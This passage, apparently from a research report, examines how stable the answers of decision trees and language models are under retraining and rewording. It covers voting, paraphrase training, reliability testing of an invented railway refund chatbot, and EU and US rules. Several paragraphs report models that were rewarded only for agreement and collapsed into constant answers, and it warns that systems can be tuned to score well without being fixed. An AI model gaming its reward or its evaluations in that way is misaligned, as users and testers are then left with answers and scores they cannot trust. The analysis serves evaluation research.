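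The third way is for the algorithm to remember its previous rule, compare it with the new one, and output whichever better meets the desired levels of accuracy and stability. A plant might keep last month's tree unless the new one is at least three percentage points more accurate. This prevents needless switching between nearly equal trees, but it makes the tree less useful for monitoring, Turney's main reason for wanting stability. If a supplier's silicon slowly gets worse, the old tree could stay in place for months, so engineers could no longer assume from an unchanged tree that the factory hadn't changed.

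### Retraining a decision tree

In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis grow a new tree each time the data is updated, but they choose one that resembles the trees they could have grown from the older data.

This requires a measure of how far apart two trees are. Bertsimas and Digalakis treat a tree as a set of paths from the root to a leaf. Each path allows a certain range of values for every attribute and ends in a prediction. The distance between paths *p* and *q* is the sum of three parts:

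- for each numerical attribute, the difference between the two upper limits plus the difference between the two lower limits, divided by twice the attribute's full range;
- for each attribute with categories, the share of categories that one path allows and the other doesn't;
- a penalty, λ, if the predictions differ.

A program then pairs the paths of the two trees to minimize the total distance. If one tree has more paths, each leftover path adds to the total.

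Suppose oven temperatures run from 800 to 1,000 degrees. One tree predicts low yield above 900 degrees and another above 910. The two pairs of matching paths each differ by 10/400, or 0.025, so the distance between the trees is 0.05. If the second tree instead splits on which of two suppliers provided the silicon, the distance is 1.5, which is 30 times as large.

Unlike Turney's agreement score, this distance reflects what an engineer or doctor sees when reading the trees. The order of the tests in a tree isn't meant to affect it, but that holds only when both trees have the same set of paths. Two trees that predict low yield exactly when a batch went through machine 3 at over 900 degrees will always make the same predictions, yet the distance between them isn't zero if one checks the machine first and the other checks the temperature first.

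The method for choosing a tree has five steps:

1. Set aside part of the training data as the "old" data.
2. Grow many trees from random resamples of the old data, with different limits on their size.
3. Do the same with all the training data.
4. For each tree from step 3, calculate its average distance from the old trees and its predictive power on patients it was not trained on.
5. Discard every tree that another tree beats on one measure and at least equals on the other, then choose from the rest.

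On average, only about five trees remained to choose from. In an example about a type of tumour, the ordinary method first produced a tree with five attributes and then, after retraining, one with two. The stable method used the same attributes both times and moved one cut-off slightly. Bertsimas and Digalakis expect a physician to trust the stable method's trees more, but they did not ask any physicians.

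The measure of predictive power was AUROC, which scores how well a tree separates patients with the outcome from those without it. Across six medical data sets, the most accurate of the remaining trees averaged 0.80, and the tree closest to the old ones averaged 0.763. Choosing the closest tree instead of the most accurate one lowered predictive power by 4.6% and reduced the distance from the old trees by 38%.

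A hospital using the ordinary method would get neither of these trees, so the 38% isn't the gain over normal practice. The loss of accuracy compared with normal practice may be smaller too, because the closest tree had a higher average AUROC than the ordinary tree on three of the six data sets. Bertsimas and Digalakis also seem to have used the same test patients to pick the most accurate tree and to score it, which would exaggerate how much accuracy is lost for stability. The distances have a similar problem, because the method picks the tree closest to a set of old trees and then reports its distance from that same set.

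### Fixed decoding

The simplest way to make a language model's answers more stable is fixed decoding, in which the software always selects the most probable token. This removes variation between runs, apart from that caused by rounding differences, but not variation between wordings. Faghih and colleagues used fixed decoding in their main tests, and the answers still changed when the wording did.

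Fixed decoding, which always picks the most probable output, doesn't add to what the model knows. If "Yes" has a probability of 52% and "No" 48%, every user who sends that wording will read "Yes". If the right answer is "No", they will all be misinformed, whereas random sampling would have given nearly half of them the right answer. A user who asks twice will also get the same answer both times, and so lose the only sign that the model was almost undecided.

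### Voting over several wordings

A system can instead ask the model several paraphrases of a question and return the most common answer. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70% of the possible wordings, a vote over five random wordings will be right 84% of the time. On a harder question that it answers correctly in only 10% of wordings, the vote will be right less than 1% of the time. Voting still makes the answers to the harder question more consistent, because two votes would match 98% of the time, compared with 82% for two single wordings.

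The results from Faghih and colleagues fit this pattern. On school maths, where most models do well, majority accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points higher than average accuracy across wordings for all 13 models. On obscure facts, where most do badly, it was higher only for GPT-4.1 and slightly lower for 11 of the others. These figures come from a vote over whether each answer was graded "correct" or "incorrect". A vote over the answers themselves could do better, because wrong answers often differ from one another and split the vote.

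Votes over different prompts seem to work better than votes over repeats of one prompt. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 each reworded maths problem 40 times. About 12% of the paraphrases raised the share of correct attempts by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. A vote over repeats of one bad wording would therefore keep returning the same error. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared the two methods for checking proofs. Votes over 12 different prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts than votes over 12 repeats of the best single prompt. However, the 12 different prompts gave different instructions for checking proofs, so they were more than paraphrases.

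*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested voting as a tool for social scientists who use language models to label text. GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, using instructions worded 20 ways. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording. Two single wordings gave the same label 71% of the time on average, while two votes, each over ten wordings, agreed 95% of the time. Some of that gain in agreement may be artificial, because two random groups of ten drawn from the same 20 wordings share five on average. Voting raised accuracy by about 9% and cost ten times as much to run.

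Liu warns that voting can also entrench a mistake that a model makes in most wordings. Voting over repeated runs can do the same. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further runs agreed with four of nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and two of eight from Claude Sonnet, so a vote would have returned all six errors.

### Training on paraphrases

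Voting has to be repeated for every question, whereas training changes the model itself. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions and their paraphrases, teaching them to restate the question, paraphrase it, check that the same option was still right, and then answer.

Choi reports consistency on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into the typical spread in accuracy across three wordings of the same question. A smaller spread is better.

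| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 8B, maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
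| Qwen 4B, maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency and accuracy each improved in five of the six cases. But Llama became more consistent in maths while losing more than five points of accuracy, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

Llama's gains are probably the least trustworthy. Choi built the test from questions this same Llama model had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would have made it look steadier. Also, only the trained models received instructions to paraphrase before answering, so some of the improvement may come from those instructions rather than the training.

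The results depend heavily on what the training rewards. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) first trained a chest X-ray model with matching answers to paraphrases as the only goal. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, as Turney's constant-output algorithm would, and its accuracy fell to the level of chance.

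They then rewarded correct answers as well as matching ones. On 158 questions, the share that flipped fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the model got three fewer right than before. On X-rays from a Spanish collection it had not trained on, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The drawback is that somebody has to supply correct answers, in this case for 500 pairs of questions.

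Researchers have seen similar failures when they reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own repeated answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), agreement reached its maximum as accuracy collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that ended up giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. Forcing the model to keep some variety in its answers only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging all answers equally during training can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority.

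Training for agreement doesn't always have this result. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) covers systems that search documents before they answer. The training rewards answers that resemble the answers to other paraphrases of the same question and, for short factual questions, also rewards accuracy. The paper reports better consistency with equal or better accuracy, even for long answers, where the training didn't use correct answers as a reference.

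It also traces some of the variation to the search for documents, which happens outside the language model. On one set of trivia questions, the documents found for two paraphrases typically overlapped by only 32.5%. When the researchers gave the model the same documents for every paraphrase, the consistency of its answers rose from 77.8% to 88.5%. A company could get part of the benefit by making the search more consistent, without retraining the model.

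### Asking the model to paraphrase the question

Faghih and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute, which they call self-paraphrasing. The model writes several paraphrases of the user's question, then answers once with all of them in its context. They hoped this would help it retrieve facts it gets right in some wordings but not others.

They tested seven models on obscure facts and report that performance improved for six, counting only correct answers. The table also includes wrong answers and the share of attempted answers that were right.

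| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
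| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

GPT-3.5 declined to answer far less often, which raised its share of correct answers by about three percentage points and its share of wrong answers by nearly 29. Most of the smaller models changed in the same way. Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o, the only model the summary counts as a failure, answered less often and was right more often when it did answer. Users who would rather read "I don't know" than a false statement might prefer that result to most of those counted as improvements.

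The comparison also covers only correctness. It doesn't show whether a user who rewords the question would get the same answer more often.

### Should users see the variation?

People who want steadier answers argue that nobody can depend on a system whose answers keep changing. The paper on document search gives the example of a bank's customer who asks how to close a savings account, then asks again in other words and gets different instructions. Both may be correct, but the customer still has to work out which to follow. Faghih and colleagues add that people phrase questions differently because of their dialect, their background or how well they know the language, and that it's unfair for them to get worse answers because of it.

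The argument against stabilizing answers is that variation is a warning, and may be the only one a user gets. If the company removes the variation but leaves the error, users will rely on the system more than they should.

There is good evidence that disagreement between predictions is a useful warning of error. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) combined five predictions from language models to label each of 1,000 cases. When all five agreed, the final labels scored 0.94 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. When the five predictions included three different labels, the score was 0.68, and with four it was 0.55.

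It is less clear whether people use such a warning well. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, conflicting passages made people doubt right answers about as much as wrong ones.

Specifying the method settles much of the dispute. More training data and training on correct answers can remove errors along with the variation, and users lose little when the variation disappears this way. Fixed decoding, memory of old rules and rewards for agreement alone add no information about what is true, so they mostly hide errors. Choosing a tree because it resembles older trees has the same weakness, although the check on predictive power limits the damage. Voting corrects errors on questions the model usually gets right but hides them on questions it usually gets wrong, and users can't tell which case applies.

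A system that votes across several wordings of a question could report the vote, for example that three of five wordings led to its answer. Users would then get one steady answer and still see how close the decision was. The system could also decline to respond when too few wordings lead to the same answer, as one of the methods in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) does. Neither measure helps with errors that the model repeats in every wording.

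A company could also show the model's own estimate of its confidence. In the study with the DeepSeek and Sonnet models, the models were asked afterwards how likely their answers were to be true, and these estimates separated right from wrong answers better than agreement between runs did. But each model made fewer than ten errors, and the result conflicts with that of Wu and colleagues, who found stated confidence close to useless. The two models' estimates also depended on wording. When the researchers reworded the request for an estimate and kept the answer the same, between 4% and 9% of the estimates crossed the 80% mark.

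## Using stability to assess a deployed system

A company that has made its chatbot's answers more stable still has to decide whether the chatbot is good enough for its customers. It needs to know how often the chatbot will answer their questions incorrectly. A benchmark score isn't enough to show this, because the benchmark contains different questions from those customers ask, and in different proportions.

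### Weighting errors by use

Software engineers describe real use with an operational profile, which gives the probability that each possible input will be the next one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined such a profile with tests of stability. Their method for systems that sort inputs into classes has four steps:

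1. Divide the possible inputs into small regions, called cells, so that all the inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
2. For each cell *i*, estimate the chance *λᵢ* that the system gets an input from that cell wrong.
3. Estimate the share *wᵢ* of real inputs that fall in the cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

With *m* cells, the error rate in use is therefore

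*w*₁*λ*₁ + *w*₂*λ*₂ + … + *wₘλₘ*.

The example below uses an invented railway company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds. Its three regions are much broader than real cells, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Region | Share of questions | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a late train | 70% | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Exchange of an unused ticket | 25% | 4% | 1.0 points |
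| Refund after a missed connection | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| All questions | 100% | | 3.9% |

A benchmark with equally many questions from each region would give an error rate of 12%, about three times the actual rate. The company can also use the weights to decide where to start, since missed connections make up a twentieth of the questions but more than a third of the errors. On the day of a strike, missed connections might make up 40% of questions, late trains 50% and exchanges 10%. The error rate would then be 13.4%, although the chatbot had not changed.

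Weighting also changed the average error in tests by Zhao and colleagues. In one, a classifier labelled points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. Weighting raised the error from 0.30%, when every cell counted equally, to 0.49%, because many inputs fell near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes. For pictures of handwritten digits, weighting lowered the error from 10.7% to 3.7%.

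However, their margin of error for the points looks too small. They put the upper limit at 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives that limit only if the number they list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit is about 0.9%.

The profile also helps testers decide what to test. The same group warns in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that testers who ignore the profile may spend their budget finding errors that users will rarely meet.

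### Where rewording comes in

Zhao and colleagues can divide images into cells because, in the image collections researchers have checked, pictures with different correct labels always differ by at least some minimum amount in their pixels. A small enough cell therefore has only one correct label. Text has no such minimum. Adding "completely" to a question about aspirin's safety can change the right answer, and two questions with few words in common can ask for the same thing.

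For a chatbot, the natural cell is one question in all its wordings. Stability under rewording is stability within that cell, and a tester who tries only one wording gets a poor estimate of *λᵢ*. If the chatbot answers correctly when the question is worded as it is on the company's help page, but fails on three in ten of the wordings that passengers type, a tester who uses only the help-page wording will record an error rate of zero when the true rate is close to 30%.

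Stability can't replace labels that show which answers are correct. Zhao and colleagues count only robustness around the correct label, because a classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture is perfectly robust but unreliable. If the railway's chatbot told everyone who missed a connection that no refund is due, and half of them were entitled to one, half of those answers would be wrong even though rewording the question never changed them.

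Labels cost money, so testers look for ways to avoid them. Where a cell contains no labelled example, Zhao and colleagues treat the classifier's most common prediction in that cell as the correct label. This works if the classifier is right on most of the cell's inputs. If there are two classes and it is wrong on 90% of the inputs, the method picks the wrong label and records an error rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that testers look for such cells and pay people to label them.

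Most real uses have far too many cells to test completely. A safer shortcut is to rank the cells by use, test the most common ones until they cover perhaps 99% of inputs, and count everything else as wrong. The railway could label its few hundred most frequent questions this way. If the remaining questions made up 4% of traffic, they would add four percentage points to the estimated error rate. That is a large increase, but it avoids assuming that untested answers are correct.

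### The parallel with psychological tests

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they can't observe reading ability or anxiety directly. They can give the same people two forms of a test, with different questions meant to measure the same trait. If the two forms rank people very differently, they can't both be good measures.

Classical test theory, which grew out of Charles Spearman's work in the early 1900s, makes this precise. It splits a person's score *X* into a stable part *T*, the average they would get over all possible forms, and a chance error *E* that differs from form to form:

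*X* = *T* + *E*.

Psychologists define the test's reliability, *r*, as the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *T*. This meaning is narrower than an engineer's and closer to stability. If the two forms are equally good and their chance errors are unrelated, *r* is the correlation between the scores on the two forms.

Now let *Y* be the truth that the test is meant to measure. If the chance errors are unrelated to *Y* as well, then

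corr(*X*, *Y*) = corr(*T*, *Y*) × √*r*.

No correlation exceeds 1, so a test's correlation with the truth can't exceed √*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two forms of the test. If two forms correlate at 0.64, neither can correlate with the truth at more than 0.8. There is no matching lower limit, so the correlation with the truth can be low even when *r* is high. For example, a tape measure gives nearly the same head size every time, but head size is a poor measure of intelligence.

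Applying test reliability to a chatbot means replacing test-takers with questions and test forms with wordings. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, and the chatbot gets 10% of each kind wrong with each of two wordings. If the errors are unrelated, the two sets of answers differ on 18% of questions and have a correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.18, or 0.64. Each set's correlation with the truth is 1 − 2 × 0.10, or 0.8, which equals the ceiling, the square root of 0.64.

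Language models rarely make unrelated errors, though. If the errors on the two wordings have a correlation of 0.6, the answers differ on only 7.2% of questions, and the ceiling rises to 0.93. If the chatbot makes the same errors on both wordings, the ceiling is 1. The actual correlation with the truth is 0.8 in every case.

The ceiling can also be too low. Suppose the chatbot always answers correctly with one wording and guesses with the other, perhaps because the second contains a confusing double negative. The two sets of answers are uncorrelated, so the formula puts the ceiling at zero, even though the answers to the first wording are all correct. The theory requires the two wordings to be equally good forms, and here they are not. Psychologists work hard to make their forms equally difficult, but nothing ensures that a language model's paraphrases will be.

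Chatbots suit the theory better than people do in one respect. A person who takes a second form may remember the first or be tired. A chatbot normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so a tester can use a hundred forms if necessary, as long as the company doesn't replace the model during testing.

### A paraphrase test for one chatbot

The railway company could test its chatbot as follows.

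The company should start with its passengers' own wordings, which vary more than a language model's paraphrases. It could search its records for passengers who asked the same thing, but two passengers seldom have quite the same ticket and delay. A better way is to write a short case, with a ticket, a journey and a delay of 47 minutes, and have several people each type the question they would ask, so that the facts and the correct answer are the same for everyone. The group should include people who write in a second language and people who type on a phone in a hurry.

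Some rewordings will leave out a fact that matters, such as the length of the delay. These are different questions, and the right response may be to ask for the missing fact. Two staff members who know the refund rules and haven't seen the chatbot's answers should check each wording and remove such cases or label them separately.

The company must also decide beforehand which flips count as harmful. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish a system that mistakes a red traffic light for green, which is dangerous, from one that mistakes green for red, which only performs badly.

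| Change between two wordings | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Different phrasing, same advice | No flip |
| Correct advice becomes "please ask our staff" | Minor flip |
| An entitled passenger reads "yes", then "no" | Harmful, because the passenger may not claim |
| A passenger without a claim reads "no", then "yes" | Harmful, because the passenger may buy a new ticket and expect the money back |
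| One wrong deadline becomes another | Harmful, though labels of "correct" and "wrong" would miss it |

Finding no harmful flips is stronger evidence of reliability when more cases are tested. Suppose the company tests *n* independent cases, each in five wordings, and finds no harmful flips. If the true share of cases with such a flip is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the true rate were 1% or more, at least about 95% of such tests would find a flip, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

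| Cases tested without a flip | Upper limit on the flip rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limits. One harmful flip in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

The 300 cases produce 1,500 answers, but the sample size is still 300, because different wordings of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. Even the cases may not be independent. Suppose they come from 30 refund rules, with ten near-identical cases for each. If the chatbot treats every case under a rule alike, the company has in effect tested 30 cases and can only claim a limit of 9.5%.

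Testing more wordings per case makes the test stricter but doesn't tighten the limit. If one in 50 ways of asking a question produces a wrong answer, five random wordings will all get the right answer about 90% of the time. The limit applies to flips among five wordings, and the flip rate among all the wordings that passengers use will be higher.

A random sample of 300 cases would also contain only about 15 missed connections, the region with the highest error rate. No flips in 15 cases is compatible with a flip rate of up to 18%. The company should therefore test, say, 100 cases from each region, then weight the results by each region's share of use. It should also repeat some questions word for word to measure how often answers change without any rewording.

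Its report on the test should give:

- the version of the model, its settings and the date;
- who wrote the wordings, how many there were for each case, and how many the staff rejected;
- the error rate weighted by use, and the share of cases that the chatbot answered correctly in all five wordings;
- the harmful flips in each region, with the upper limit and the rate of change between identical runs;
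- the cases that the chatbot got wrong in every wording.

The last item is easy to forget when testing stability. If the chatbot never flips in 300 randomly chosen cases but gets 12 of them wrong in all five wordings, its flip rate is below about 1% and its error rate is about 4%.

An assessment should report harmful flips separately because an average can hide them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* likewise leaves safety out of its overall score, since a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

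### Monitoring after release

A test result applies to one version of the system, one pattern of use and one set of refund rules, and all three can change after release.

The supplier may change the model. To detect this, the company can send the same 300 questions every week and count the answers that differ from the week before. Turney's argument about monitoring a factory applies here too, because chance variation in an unstable system would hide such a change.

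If identical runs normally differ on 1% of answers, the company will see about three changes a week and rarely more than seven, so an update that alters ten more answers will stand out. If identical runs differ on 20%, the company will see about 60 changes a week, and usually between 46 and 74, so ten more would go unnoticed.

The system needs to be stable here, but it must also respond when something real has changed. An unstable system still has some use, because the company could ask each question 20 times a week and compare the weekly averages, though this would cost 20 times as much.

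Passengers may also start asking about other topics, as they would during a strike. The company can track this without labelling any answers, because it only has to sort the incoming questions by topic. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the operational profile from live data and adding a method that detects sudden shifts. By combining each topic's new share of questions with its old error rate, the company would know on the first day of the strike that its chatbot was probably giving wrong answers to more than one question in eight.

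The third change is the hardest to detect from the chatbot's answers. Suppose the railway shortens the deadline for claims from 60 days to 30. A chatbot that still has the old rule will keep telling passengers they have 60 days, however they word the question, and the weekly comparison will show nothing unusual. Turney's engineers ran their algorithm on fresh factory data each time, so a change in the factory could change the tree. A trained chatbot gets no new data unless somebody supplies it, so stable answers are not evidence that the facts are unchanged. Staff have to update the correct answers whenever a rule changes, and check a sample of live answers against them.

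### What frameworks and laws require

Of the main texts on consistency, only a research proposal calls for testing the effects of rewording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from a group at Princeton University, sets out twelve measures for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. To measure robustness to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They then divided the agent's average accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1.

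Gains and losses cancel out in this ratio. The results that Faghih and colleagues published for GPT-4.1 give a ratio of about 0.98 on obscure facts and 0.95 on school maths. The model would look steadier on obscure facts, although its mismatch rate there was more than four times as high as on school maths.

The same paper contains a better formula, but uses it only for repeated runs of a task. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on the task is

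(2*p* − 1)².

The score is 1 for five successes in five runs, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It is the chance that two runs agree, *p*² + (1 − *p*)², rescaled so that its minimum is 0 instead of 0.5, which makes it closely related to Turney's measure of stability. If testers applied it across different wordings, it would count changes from success to failure and from failure to success. They would still have to report accuracy beside it, because five failures in five runs also score 1.

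The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents mostly coped well with technical faults such as failed tool requests, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied substantially. The latest models generally showed only modest improvements. One of the two sets of tasks, which simulates an airline's customer service, had only 26 usable tasks, so one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

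They recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to full use, and higher levels where nobody checks its output. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. The railway's chatbot works on its own, because passengers act on its answers directly. They also warn that a company could tune a system to score well without fixing what makes it fail.

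Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has legal force but is much less specific. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to remain consistently so throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The article doesn't mention rewording. A provider could use a paraphrase test as evidence of robustness, but "consistently" seems to refer to the level of performance over time, and a system's accuracy can stay the same while its answers to individual questions change.

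These duties do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A chatbot that only explains train refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

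In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and to monitor it in use. The framework is voluntary and leaves the choice of tests to the organisation, so it doesn't require anyone to test whether rewording a question changes the system's answer.

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they use. But the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Proposed Rule 707, if adopted, would apply the standards for experts to AI output that a party presents without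 an expert.

After six months of public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to recommend the proposal for now. The committee rewrote the draft and planned to hear from technical experts in the autumn, partly to find out whether the courts need such a rule. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). An undated Law360 report, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

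Under the new draft, a party would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The draft's note lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the output "can be reproduced or audited". Neither the draft nor the note requires anyone to test whether rewording the input changes the output.

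Reproducing an output is a weaker check. A lawyer could try 20 wordings, keep the one that produced a helpful answer, and show that the chatbot gives this answer every time it receives that exact prompt. Only the other 19 wordings would show that the answer depended on the phrasing. The opposing side might be able to present them, because the note mentions that a party could attack AI evidence by showing "prior inconsistencies", as lawyers do with a witness.
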